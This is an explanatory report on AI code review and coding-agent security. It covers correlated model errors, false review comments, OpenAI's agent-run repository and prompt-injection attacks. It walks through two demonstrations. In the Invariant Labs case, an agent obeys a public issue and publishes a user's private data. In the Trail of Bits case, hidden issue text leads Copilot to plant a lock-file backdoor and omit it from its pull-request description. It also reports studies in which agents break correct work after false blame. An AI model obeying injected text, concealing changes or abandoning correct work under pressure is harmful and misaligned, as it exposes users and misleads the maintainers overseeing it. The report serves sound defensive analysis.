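| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4%, then 82.8% |

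Codex repaired nearly two-thirds of its own failures, so a reviewer can catch many mistakes made by the same product. Claude repaired more of Codex's failures, but it was also the better programmer in this test and would probably have repaired more even if both models tended to miss the same kinds of mistakes. When Codex reviewed Claude's code, it made the code worse, so using a different model as the reviewer helps only if that model is good enough.

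Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer rather than from combining two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

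This is a single-author preprint, and Song had to discard one run because its records might not have been real model output. A more basic limit is that planted errors are not mistakes the authoring model made itself, so an experiment with them can show that two models notice different things, but not that a model overlooks the mistakes it tends to make.

Research outside code review suggests that models share mistakes and that using different providers only partly removes the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own provider. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading models from different providers shared errors about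 as much as Google's models did with each other (average correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). A maintainer who sees Claude and Codex approve the same change therefore has less evidence than two independent approvals would provide.

Shared blind spots are different from self-preference, which is a tendency to favour one's own output. A model with no self-preference would still approve a leap-year rule that it believed. For code, the evidence of self-preference is weak. *Style, Not Self* (2026) asked models to choose between two solutions to short programming tasks without saying which model wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek itself also preferred Claude's, about 64% of the time. The remaining gap disappeared once the researchers removed differences in surface style, such as the amount of documentation. DeepSeek preferred the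 other model's code in every pairing. This fits the finding that products do not comment less on their own pull requests. For maintainers, gaps in a same-product reviewer's knowledge are probably a bigger concern than favouritism.

### When the description sways the reviewer

A coding agent that wrongly believes its change is safe will usually say so in the pull request's description, which can also pass the mistake on to the reviewer.

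Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested how such claims affect the search for security flaws. They used 497 real source files, of which 247 contained a known vulnerability and 250 were versions in which the project had fixed one. They asked six models about each file in neutral terms, and then again after stating firmly that the code was free of that type of vulnerability. Four of the models responded as follows:

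| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told secure | Fixed files flagged, neutral | Fixed files flagged, told secure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini had little ability to find flaws even in the neutral condition, where it flagged nearly every file, fixed or not. Its drop therefore reflects little loss of ability. The reassurance mostly changed how willing the models were to report a flaw. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Shahriar and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a separate study of eight models.

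For the two newer Claude models, the reassurance may not have hidden any real findings. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked whether each alarm on a vulnerable file named the actual vulnerability. For Sonnet, 42.4% of alarms did in the neutral condition and 58.5% did with the reassurance. Multiplying these rates by the share of files flagged shows that Sonnet correctly identified about 41% of the vulnerabilities without the reassurance and 44% with it. The same calculation for Opus gives 52% and 55%, so the alarms that disappeared were mostly wrong.

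A description that only says the code is secure is a mild test of a review agent, though, because real descriptions give reasons. Working on isolated copies of 20 real projects, Alexopoulos and colleagues used persuasive descriptions to get Claude Code or CodeRabbit to approve 32 of 33 changes that reintroduced known vulnerabilities. With plain descriptions, the reviewers had rejected 29 of the 33. Their mistake was to treat the author's argument for the change as evidence about the code.

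These results matter for ordinary errors too because the same remedy applies, even though the descriptions were written deliberately and an honest coding agent will rarely argue so hard for a bad change. When the researchers removed the description, and where necessary the commit message and code comments, the reviewers again caught every change they had rejected under a plain description. *Trusting the Tool* cites another study in which hiding unverifiable comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. It also cites a conflicting result from Thornton, who found that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models in a benchmark of 100 samples.

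Without the description, a reviewer doesn't know what a change is for and can't tell whether it does the job. In Song's experiment, though, reviewers that saw only the work, without the original request, scored slightly higher for the two weaker models and about the same for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance. A maintainer could run one security review on the code alone and another review that compares the change with the issue.

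Reviewers can also let through material that takes effect later. In the Ghostcommit demonstration of July 2026, AI reviewers passed a change that included an image containing instructions, and a coding agent later followed them.

### False comments that the author obeys

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that LLMs frequently judge correct code as failing its requirements. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorted developers' replies to review agents on real pull requests and found that developers accepted the feedback in 114 discussions and said the suggestion was incorrect in 67. In one of the 67, the agent warned that a change had removed Java setup steps and would break the build, but those steps had never existed. A developer dismissed the comment, but a coding agent might have acted on it and added the steps.

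Several experiments suggest that coding agents often give in to mistaken feedback. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) sent mistaken complaints to agents during coding tasks. Standard agents edited source files after more than half of them, which wasted effort and broke working code. Agents made these edits even when they did not explicitly agree with the complaint, so an agent that replies sceptically may still have changed the code.

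*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher test of 365 tasks. In each task, the agent had correct work and then received a message that falsely blamed that work for a later failure. In one example, a senior colleague blamed a website's certificate settings for an error. The agent recognised that deleting the settings would take down the secure site, but deleted them anyway. The worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged the work after finding the evidence that supported it, so pointing an agent to the evidence may not be enough.

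That 60% is a poor estimate of the rate for review comments, because it comes from the worst of the 14 models and Mao and colleagues designed the tasks so that the agent could not check the accusation. A coding agent can often check a claim about code by running it. But their agents did more damage to work they had just finished than to older work with saved evidence, and AI reviews usually arrive within minutes of the pull request, when the work is still recent.

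In the contest experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the reviewer edited the code directly, with no check to stop a mistaken criticism from becoming a change. Codex broke 13 of Claude's 106 working programs this way and repaired only three of the failing ones. An author who could have rejected Codex's edits, or run the program on a few examples, might have kept most of the 13 working.

A model could filter out bad comments before they reach the coding agent. Lin and colleagues tried this with CodeRabbit's comments, and GPT-5.1 identified only 3% to 15% of the ones that developers had rejected. Evidently a model has trouble recognizing false comments, at least when it is given only the comment and the changed lines. A small model trained on developers' past replies did better. It caught 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged had been rejected. But developers rejected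 56% of all comments, so flagging every comment would have been right 56% of the time.

In the *Thinking-in-Bets* experiments, rules telling the coding agent to resist criticism made one model leave the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports on unfinished work. Results were better when the agent first recorded which requirements it had tested and then answered the complaint. It could ask for a concrete failing case when someone criticised a tested part, and still revise the untested parts. This cut unnecessary edits by 38% to 60%. The agent also responded to every valid report on unfinished work, though there were only 11.

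Developers of coding agents have had little reason to train them to leave good code alone. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks mainly reward resolving issues and give no credit for this restraint.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, coding agents open 100 pull requests, and 10 are defective. One review agent catches six of the defective ones. Another catches only three because it overlooks the same kinds of mistakes as the coding agents. If the coding agents correctly fix everything the reviewer catches, four defective pull requests remain with the first reviewer and seven with the second.

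Now suppose that each reviewer also makes a false comment on 20% of the 90 sound pull requests, which is 18 of them. The coding agent obeys half of these comments, and a third of the resulting edits break something. Three sound pull requests become defective:

| | Reviewer that catches 60% | Reviewer that catches 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects missed | 4 | 7 |
| Defects added | 3 | 3 |
| Defective pull requests after review | 7 | 10 |

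The second reviewer has not reduced the number of defective pull requests, which was 10 to begin with. Its record would still look respectable, because it found three real bugs and the coding agent fixed them all.

Review also becomes less useful as the author improves. If only four of the 100 pull requests had been defective, the better reviewer would have removed 2.4 defects on average and added 3.2. Something similar may have happened when Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, since they contained few errors and Codex could break the many programs that already worked.

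How the coding agent treats comments matters as much as which reviewer the maintainer picks. With the better reviewer and the original 10 defects, an agent that ignores all the false comments but also half of the true ones leaves seven defective pull requests, as many as the agent that obeyed half of the false ones. An agent that tested each claim before editing would, if the tests were reliable, fix the six real defects the reviewer found and leave the other 18 pull requests alone, so four defective pull requests would remain.

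## A product written and reviewed by agents at OpenAI

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started a software product in an empty repository and decided not to write any of its code themselves. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the application, the tests, the documentation and the team's internal tools. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months. The repository grew to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day, while the team grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product, and a few outsiders are testing it.

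The million lines came in 1,500 pull requests averaging about 670 lines each, so an engineer who wanted to read everything would have had to read more than 2,000 new lines a day. The team had agents do nearly all of the reviewing instead.

### The review loop

An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change and opens a pull request. It is then instructed to review its own work, request reviews from other agents, answer their comments and revise until every reviewing agent is satisfied. Codex often merges the pull request itself. People may also review the pull request, but they don't have to.

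At first the loop sometimes failed to end. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that the coding agent was "willing to be bullied" by the review agent, so a pull request could keep changing indefinitely. The team then instructed the review agents to lean towards merging and leave out minor problems, and allowed the coding agent to reject or postpone comments.

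Letting the coding agent push back makes sense because coding agents readily damage working code when a reviewer is wrong. But a reviewer told to lean towards merging will presumably let more defects through, and Lopopolo doesn't say how many. The review agents can also work from the same written guidance as the coding agent, so a mistake in that guidance could mislead both.

Besides reading code, Codex can start a separate copy of the application for each change, click through it and search its logs. For a reported bug, it can record a video of the failure, fix the code and record a second video of the application working. An agent that did this with the date library would have seen that it still crashed on 29 February after the leap-year "fix".

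### Where people still decide

The engineers choose what to build, turn user feedback into conditions a feature must meet, and judge the results. Codex is supposed to ask a person when a task needs judgement. According to Lopopolo, most human review now happens after the merge. He reads a sample of the code to see where the agents are struggling, much as the technical lead of a 500-person organisation might.

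People also control releases. A person creates the release branch (the copy of the code that will go to users), and someone must approve a quick test of the application before the release goes out. This protects users better than it protects the codebase, because other agents can read a bad change and build on it as soon as it is merged.

The engineers have trouble keeping up with the code. Lopopolo said he had often lost track of its state, and that he once didn't know a colleague had replaced the tool Codex used to control the application. The team holds a 45-minute meeting every day, largely to tell each other what has changed.

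By January 2026, each engineer was handling five to ten pull requests a day, and switching between them was exhausting. The team built a system, Symphony, to take over supervising the agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*, Symphony monitors a project board, assigns each open task its own agent and restarts agents that crash. The agents can also add tasks to the board, so one agent's mistaken description of a problem can become another agent's assignment.

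When an engineer rejects a pull request under Symphony, the system discards all the work and the next agent starts from scratch. Lopopolo treats the rejection as a chance to work out what went wrong and fix it before the next attempt.

### Bad patterns that agents copied

Codex copies patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones. Suppose one agent guesses the format of some incoming data instead of checking it. A later agent working on a similar feature finds that code, assumes it is the project's normal practice and guesses too. The next agent then has two examples to find. The error spreads without any agent writing a false comment or following a bad instruction, so a filter on issues and comments would not catch it.

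At first, the engineers cleaned up this "AI slop", as they called it, by hand. They spent every Friday on it, a fifth of their working week, and still couldn't keep up. They then wrote rules into the repository. For example, agents must use shared helper code rather than write their own versions, and they must not guess at the format of data.

Codex now runs recurring background tasks that look for code breaking these rules, update a quality grade for each part of the product and open pull requests to fix what they find. Another recurring agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and opens pull requests to correct it. Accurate documentation matters more here than in most projects because the agents rely on it for guidance. The team had earlier put all its guidance in one large instruction file, which quickly filled with outdated rules. The file is now about 100 lines long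 and points to more detailed documents.

Lopopolo reports that most of the repair pull requests for code take less than a minute to review and then merge automatically. Frequent small repairs limit how many copies of a bad pattern accumulate. However, in under a minute a reviewer can see that a change looks like the intended repair, but probably can't confirm that the program still behaves as before. A mistaken rule could also do more damage than a single bad example, because the repair agents would apply it everywhere. One of the podcast's hosts raised a similar worry about rules that turn out to need exceptions, and Lopopolo replied that the agents' prompts let them push back. This helps only if an agent recognises that a rule needs an exception.

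### Mechanical checks and agents' opinions

The team also uses checks that don't depend on a model's judgement. Tests run the code and compare the result with the expected one. Linters read the code without running it and report breaches of fixed rules, such as a limit on file size. Structural tests check which parts of a program depend on which others. OpenAI's product is divided into layers, and code in each layer may use only certain other layers. If Codex writes code that breaks this rule, the check fails until the code is changed. The team writes its linters' error messages for agents, with instructions for fixing the problem.

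In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls such checks "computational" and review agents "inferential". Unlike a linter, a review agent reads the pull request's description, so its answer can change with the wording. It may also share the coding agent's mistaken assumptions. Review agents work mostly by reading. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best review agent missed more than a quarter of known bugs in public projects and ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

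But a mechanical check catches only what its rule covers, and someone has to think of the rule first. Lopopolo gives the example of an alert caused by a network call with no time limit. He has Codex add the limit and update the documentation to require one on every network call. An agent may still overlook a documented rule, so the team turns such rules into automatic checks when the documentation proves insufficient.

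Codex also wrote the tests and linters. A coding agent that gets the leap-year rule wrong may write a test that expects 29 February 1900 to exist, and its faulty code will pass. Such a test adds little evidence beyond the agent's own opinion that the code is correct. A test that existed before the change, or one that takes its expected dates from a published calendar, is much better evidence.

Even good tests miss much of what maintainers care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected many agent-written patches that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, cautions that the agents had only one attempt and that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. OpenAI's loop gives Codex further attempts,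 but most of the feedback comes from other agents.

A check also has to be able to stop a merge, and few of the OpenAI team's checks can. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it rather than hold up the change. This saves time if the test is unreliable, but a real fault that appears only occasionally can cause the same pattern of failures. Lopopolo said that in Symphony, a written instruction that the tests must pass can replace code that would enforce it. Code still determines whether each test passes, but an agent then decides whether a failure stops the merge.

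### How much the account can support

Lopopolo's account is good evidence that a small team can build a working product with this process. The quality of the code is hard to judge from his account, because he doesn't report how many defects reached users or how many changes the team had to undo.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. No second team built the same product by hand for comparison. He also said in the interview that for the first month and a half the process was ten times slower than he would have been alone. His estimate doesn't include the price of running the agents. Latent Space estimates that a billion tokens a day, the level of use he recommends, costs roughly $2,000 to $3,000.

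OpenAI sells Codex, and Böckeler (2026) points out in *Harness Engineering* that the company benefits if people believe AI can maintain code. She also objects that the measures Lopopolo describes protect the code's internal quality but don't verify what the product does. That is a little too harsh, since Codex does operate the application to test its changes. But the same agent usually judges whether the application worked, and without a count of failures we can't know how reliable its judgement is.

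Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results will carry over to other repositories. His team started with an empty repository and could arrange it entirely around the agents, and he doesn't know how well the code's structure will hold up over years.

Similar accounts mostly come from companies that also sell coding agents. Cursor published two in early 2026, which the blog survey *Harness Engineering* (2026) discusses alongside OpenAI's. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* reported OpenAI's claim that merged pull requests rose sixfold in three weeks on some teams using Symphony. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the extra changes.

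*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* provides outside data on how widespread the decline in human review is, with separate figures for "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once. In early 2024, another person formally reviewed about half of these developers' pull requests. That share later fell below 30%, though only to about 40% in a fixed set of active repositories.

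### A firm that asked for twice the output

The most detailed outside evidence comes from a firm that kept its human reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief decided that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests.

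The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things changed over the same period, and the researchers' more cautious estimate of the gain from AI use is 46%. They found that adopting AI led to a clear gain in repositories created since 2022 but only a small, statistically uncertain one in older repositories. This is another reason not to generalise from OpenAI's project, which began with an empty repository.

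Reviewing became the bottleneck because the number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the amount of code. The company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by automating:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
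| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Reviewers with double the load probably read some of them less closely than they used to, though a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

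Waiting times show the same pressure. At the 2025 peak, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours, and this figure then fell. Among pull requests with a written human comment, the equivalent figure rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. He et al. conclude that the company had sped up by sending fewer changes through careful human review, and that the review had not become faster.

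Despite all this, the usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, became a slightly smaller share of the total. If lighter reviewing had let through a lot of obviously broken code, reverts should have risen sharply, so this is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

The merge rate adds little to that evidence, because a project that reviews more leniently will merge more of whatever it receives. Reverts are more informative but miss many faults, because someone has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo it. When an agent can write a fix in minutes, developers have less reason to revert. According to estimates by He and colleagues, AI use raised the number of bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times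 for pull requests overall. They could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones from AI-written code. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier.

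## A malicious issue read through GitHub's tool server

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how an attacker could use a single issue to get an agent to publish private information about its own user. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, researchers at the Zurich security company, demonstrated the attack on repositories set up for the purpose.

The agent was Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application and connected to GitHub through GitHub's own tool server. The test account owned a public repository containing a Pac-Man game, as well as several private repositories containing personal information.

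### From the issue to the pull request

The attack took five steps:

1. The attacker posted an issue in the game's repository, with instructions to publish information about the owner. GitHub lets any account post issues in a public repository.
2. The user asked Claude to look at the open issues, and Claude fetched them. Anyone may read public issues, so this needed no special permission, but it put the attacker's text into the agent's input.
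3. Claude followed the instructions as if its user had written them. No GitHub permission covers this step. It is the trust decision that failed.
4. Claude read the private repositories. It could do so because the user's credential covered them as well as the game.
5. Claude wrote what it had found into a change to the game's README, the file that introduces a project, and opened a pull request. The same credential allowed it to write to the public repository, where anyone can read a pull request.

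The pull request revealed the name of a private repository and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, this information was visible to everyone as soon as the pull request existed, so requiring a person to approve every merge would not have prevented the leak.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

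### An architectural problem or a careless setup

Invariant Labs says the code of GitHub's MCP server has no flaw, although it introduces its finding as a critical vulnerability "with the official GitHub MCP server". Every tool worked as intended. The server received valid requests with a valid credential, and nothing in a request to read a private file shows whether the user or a stranger's issue prompted it. GitHub could make the server refuse such requests, but reading private code and opening pull requests are among the reasons people install it. Invariant Labs therefore calls the problem architectural and argues that GitHub cannot solve it alone by patching the server. The protection, it says, has to cover the whole system of model, application, tools and credentials.

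They also say that the attack affects any agent using the server, whatever the model. Their evidence is thin, since they describe one model in one application and give no success rate. Later results are mixed. Isbarov and colleagues used an issue to get another coding agent, Cline, to list its owner's private repositories in a public reply. But their attempts to extract a credential through a pull request's description all failed against three Gemini models. A public issue later led to a leak of private code through GitHub's Agentic Workflows.

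Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or one in 3.3 million items, and more than half were aimed at maintainers' own agents. When they replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Attackers rarely try this, then, and many attempts would fail against current models. The count excludes attacks in visible text, which is what Invariant Labs used.

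flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, a post on a security blog, rejects the whole framing. On this reading, the user gave an agent far too much access and then approved its actions without reading them. GitHub has long offered tokens limited to chosen repositories, and using one costs nothing. The post also objects that Invariant Labs sells the kind of product it recommends as the solution.

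Many programmers made the same argument in *GitHub MCP exploited*, a thread on the forum Hacker News. Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem, but replied that people want general agents without having to grant them access one repository at a time. Some other participants admitted they had given up on GitHub's long list of permissions and created a token with access to everything.

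The critics are right about this case, because a token limited to the game's repository would have left Claude no private repositories to read. But some tasks require an agent to read a stranger's issue and private code in the same session. For example, the date library's maintainer might also have a private application that uses the library, and ask an agent whether a newly reported bug affects the application. Invariant Labs' point still holds for tasks like this one, because a token can limit which repositories the agent reaches, but not whether it may copy something from one into another.

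### Willison's three conditions

The open-source developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads text that an attacker can control.
- It has some way to send data out.

In the demonstration, the private repositories, the issue and the pull request each met one of the three conditions. Willison wrote in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, his first comment on the case, that he had mainly worried about users combining several tool servers that each met one condition. GitHub's server met all three by itself.

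Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the leak. An agent that read only collaborators' issues would never have received the attacker's text. An agent that could not publish anything might have read the private files, but it could have reported their contents only to its user. The third condition is the hardest to rule out, because an agent can also send data by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Blocking pull requests is therefore not enough if the agent has a web browser.

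A public project uses the agent to read strangers' bug reports and propose fixes, so removing the second or third condition defeats much of its purpose. Removing access to private data usually sacrifices the least, which is a good reason to follow flyingpenguin's advice about tokens even if the problem is architectural.

Willison's conditions concern data theft. An agent with no access to private data could still follow an instruction in an issue to weaken a security check in public code. We also can't use the conditions to predict how often an attack will work, since the model may refuse.

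### The pull request as another agent's input

Claude's pull request was itself text written by an agent in a public repository. Invariant Labs stopped there, and no second agent read it. If the project had used a review agent, it would probably have read the pull request within minutes.

The review agent would also have had reason to trust the pull request. If Claude was using a personal access token, GitHub would have attributed the pull request to the repository's owner, and a check on the author would have let it through. The review agent might then have repeated the private details in its summary, creating another public copy for the owner to remove. An attacker could also have asked Claude to include instructions for the review agent, which would have appeared under the owner's name.

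Some projects already have their agents act on text in public threads. Two-thirds of the 2,281 pieces of hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found were notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents, for example to claim a task or hand it over. Anyone who can comment can imitate such a note. In 10 projects, the researchers found 47 notes that recorded an approval or a bypassed check.

GitHub's tool server now also lets one agent give work to another directly. The documentation GitHub (2026) published with version 1.4.0 in June lists tools for assigning Copilot to an issue and requesting a review from it. Since January, an agent assigning Copilot to an issue has been able to add its own instructions, according to GitHub (2026). An agent that has obeyed a malicious issue could presumably pass the attacker's request to Copilot this way. The Copilot tools are off unless the user enables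 them.

### Proposed fixes

Invariant Labs mainly proposes letting an agent work with only one repository per session. A program between the agent and its tools records which repository the agent has used and blocks calls to any other. In the demonstration, this would have stopped Claude when it moved from the game's issues to the private repositories. A full version also has to cover searches, which can return results from many repositories at once.

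The rule doesn't need to recognise a malicious instruction. Invariant Labs reports that many off-the-shelf detectors missed its attack, and Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker can reword an issue to get past a detector, but rewording doesn't change which repository the agent tries to open.

This rule prevents the agent from doing any task that spans repositories. One participant in the Hacker News thread suggested a looser rule, that a session may meet at most two of Willison's three conditions. The date library's agent could then read both the stranger's issue and the private application, but it would have to report to the maintainer privately. The looser rule seems better for such a task, though it is harder to enforce because the software has to track every way the agent could send data out.

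Requiring approval for tool calls is the most familiar fix and probably the weakest. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that checking every call becomes burdensome, and that a confirmation protects the user only if they read all the details. Another Hacker News participant suggested asking for confirmation when the agent is about to write to a public repository, which would mean far fewer prompts. In the demonstration, that prompt could have shown the user their own salary in the text of the proposed change.

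### What GitHub has changed

GitHub has since added several protections to the server. The two that are on by default would not have stopped this attack.

| Protection | On by default? | Effect on the 2025 attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking credentials in calls that involve public repositories | Yes, on the server GitHub hosts | None, because a salary is not a credential |
| Removing hidden text from issues and pull requests | Yes | None, because the instructions were visible |
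| Lockdown mode | No | Blocks the attacker's issue |
| Read-only mode | No | Blocks the pull request |

GitHub (2025) introduced the scan for credentials in August and acknowledged that it won't stop leaks of other data. The following month, GitHub (2025) made its hosted server generally available, with short-lived credentials as an alternative to personal access tokens. Short-lived credentials would not have helped in the demonstration, because Claude used the credential on the attacker's behalf and the attacker didn't need to steal it.

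Lockdown mode, which GitHub (2025) added in December along with the removal of hidden text, deals most directly with the attack. In public repositories, it withholds issues, pull requests and comments by people who cannot push changes to the repository. DevClass had called an early proposal of this kind "interesting but crude", because it would also filter out many useful contributions. GitHub itself recommends turning lockdown mode off for agents that triage issues from the public, and relying on other safety controls.

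Lockdown mode was still optional in August 2026, when Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tested it on a repository where the tester was not a collaborator. The server correctly withheld an outsider's issue. It also withheld an issue whose author apparently had push access, because the tester's token could not look up the author's permissions. This failure is safe, but it makes the mode nearly useless for reading other people's projects.

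Lockdown mode has had flaws of its own. Aikido (2026) lists faulty permission checks, fixed in version 1.0.3, that could have let a malicious user's text through. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) describes another flaw, in versions up to 1.1.1. When several people used the same server, the server could check authors' permissions with the first person's credentials instead of the requester's.

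Even when it works correctly, lockdown mode filters text by the account that posted it. It would have withheld the attacker's issue, but a second agent using the server in lockdown mode could still have read the pull request that Claude opened with the owner's credential.

GitHub has not built the one-repository rule into the server. GitHub (2026) announced in July that the server supports a new version of MCP that has no sessions. This may make the rule harder to add, because the software around the server would have to track what an agent has already read. GitHub's separate gateway, a program that sits between agents and tool servers, comes closer to what Invariant Labs proposed. According to its release notes, the gateway now has labels that tie private data to the repository it came from, which allows finer control over where that data may go.

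## Issues assigned to a coding agent

An attacker who wants to put malicious code into a project can post an issue and wait for a maintainer to assign it to a coding agent, which then receives the attacker's text as its task. The maintainer will have looked at the issue before assigning it, but how much that helps depends on whether the issue page showed everything the agent received and on what the agent can do afterwards.

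### The limits on Copilot's coding agent

GitHub now calls Copilot's coding agent "Copilot cloud agent". According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, the agent reacts to an assigned issue with an eyes emoji and then opens a draft pull request, and a session times out after an hour. The agent works in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, where it can run the project's tests and linters before it pushes anything. Developers can also review the changes on a branch before opening the pull request.

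GitHub documents most of the limits below. The limits on repositories and secrets come from an older Microsoft description, *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*.

| | Default limit | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can start it | Users with write access | Owners can let automations respond to other people |
| Repositories | Only the one where it is working | |
| Branches | One new branch, with a name starting "copilot/" | If someone calls Copilot on an existing pull request, it pushes to that pull request's branch |
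| Secrets | Only those placed in Copilot's own environment | |
| Internet | A firewall with a list of permitted sites | Owners can change the list or turn the firewall off |
| Workflows on its pull requests | Wait for approval from a user with write access | Owners can let them run automatically |
| Merging | A person must review and merge, and whoever requested the pull request cannot approve it | |

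These limits would contain many attacks. The Invariant Labs demonstration depended on Claude moving from a public repository to private ones, which Copilot's coding agent cannot do. But an attacker who wants bad code in the repository the agent is working in needs only the one branch and a person to merge it. The firewall also does little to stop this, since GitHub describes it as a way to manage the risk of data leaks.

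The rule against approving one's own request matters most in repositories that require approvals. If a project has one maintainer and doesn't require approvals, the person who assigned the issue can presumably merge the result alone.

### A backdoor behind a request for translations

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* how an outsider could use Copilot to get a backdoor into a project. The attack targeted a small web application that the company had written for the demonstration.

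In the issue, the attacker praised the application and asked for Spanish and French versions. The issue also contained instructions that GitHub's page did not display, so the maintainer and Copilot were working from different texts:

| Stage | What the maintainer sees | What Copilot receives or does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue | A polite request for two more languages | The same request, plus instructions that seem to come from its user |
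| Session | Copilot working on translations | Installs a genuine translation package, then downloads and runs the attacker's script |
| Pull request | Translations, a new dependency and changes to a long machine-written file | Includes the attacker's change to that file and leaves the script out of its description |

The machine-written file was a lock file, which records the exact version and download address of every package a program depends on. The attacker's script replaced one address, so the application would install an altered copy of a legitimate package. Once the application was running, the altered package let the attacker run commands on the application's server.

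Trail of Bits chose the lock file because programmers rarely review changes to lock files and hardly ever check each address in them. Adding translations also gave Copilot a good reason to change the file, so the change would not have surprised a reviewer who noticed it.

Copilot could not tell genuine markers in its input from ones the attacker had typed, so it mistook the attacker's instructions for its user's.

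The attack succeeded without breaking any access limits. A user with write access started Copilot, which pushed to its own branch and left the merge to a person. The firewall let the download through because it checks which site a file comes from, and the attacker had put the file on a permitted site.

GitHub's filter for hidden text did not help either. It already removed HTML comments, so Trail of Bits hid the instructions elsewhere in the issue's formatting. GitHub's current documentation gives HTML comments as an example of what it filters but doesn't include a full list, so maintainers can't tell from it whether other hiding places still work.

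The security scans that GitHub documents today might also miss this backdoor. GitHub checks the new dependencies Copilot adds against its database of known malicious and vulnerable packages, but the altered package had a legitimate name. Another scan looks for security flaws in the code Copilot writes, and here the harmful code was in a package stored outside the repository. A simple automatic check that rejects any lock file with a download address outside the official package index would have worked better, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a suspicious issue.

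Trail of Bits published the issue and the resulting pull request, which are good evidence that the attack worked at least once. The company reports no success rate. It also studied how Copilot's input was arranged before writing the instructions, and an attacker who had not done so might well have failed.

### Hidden text in real issues

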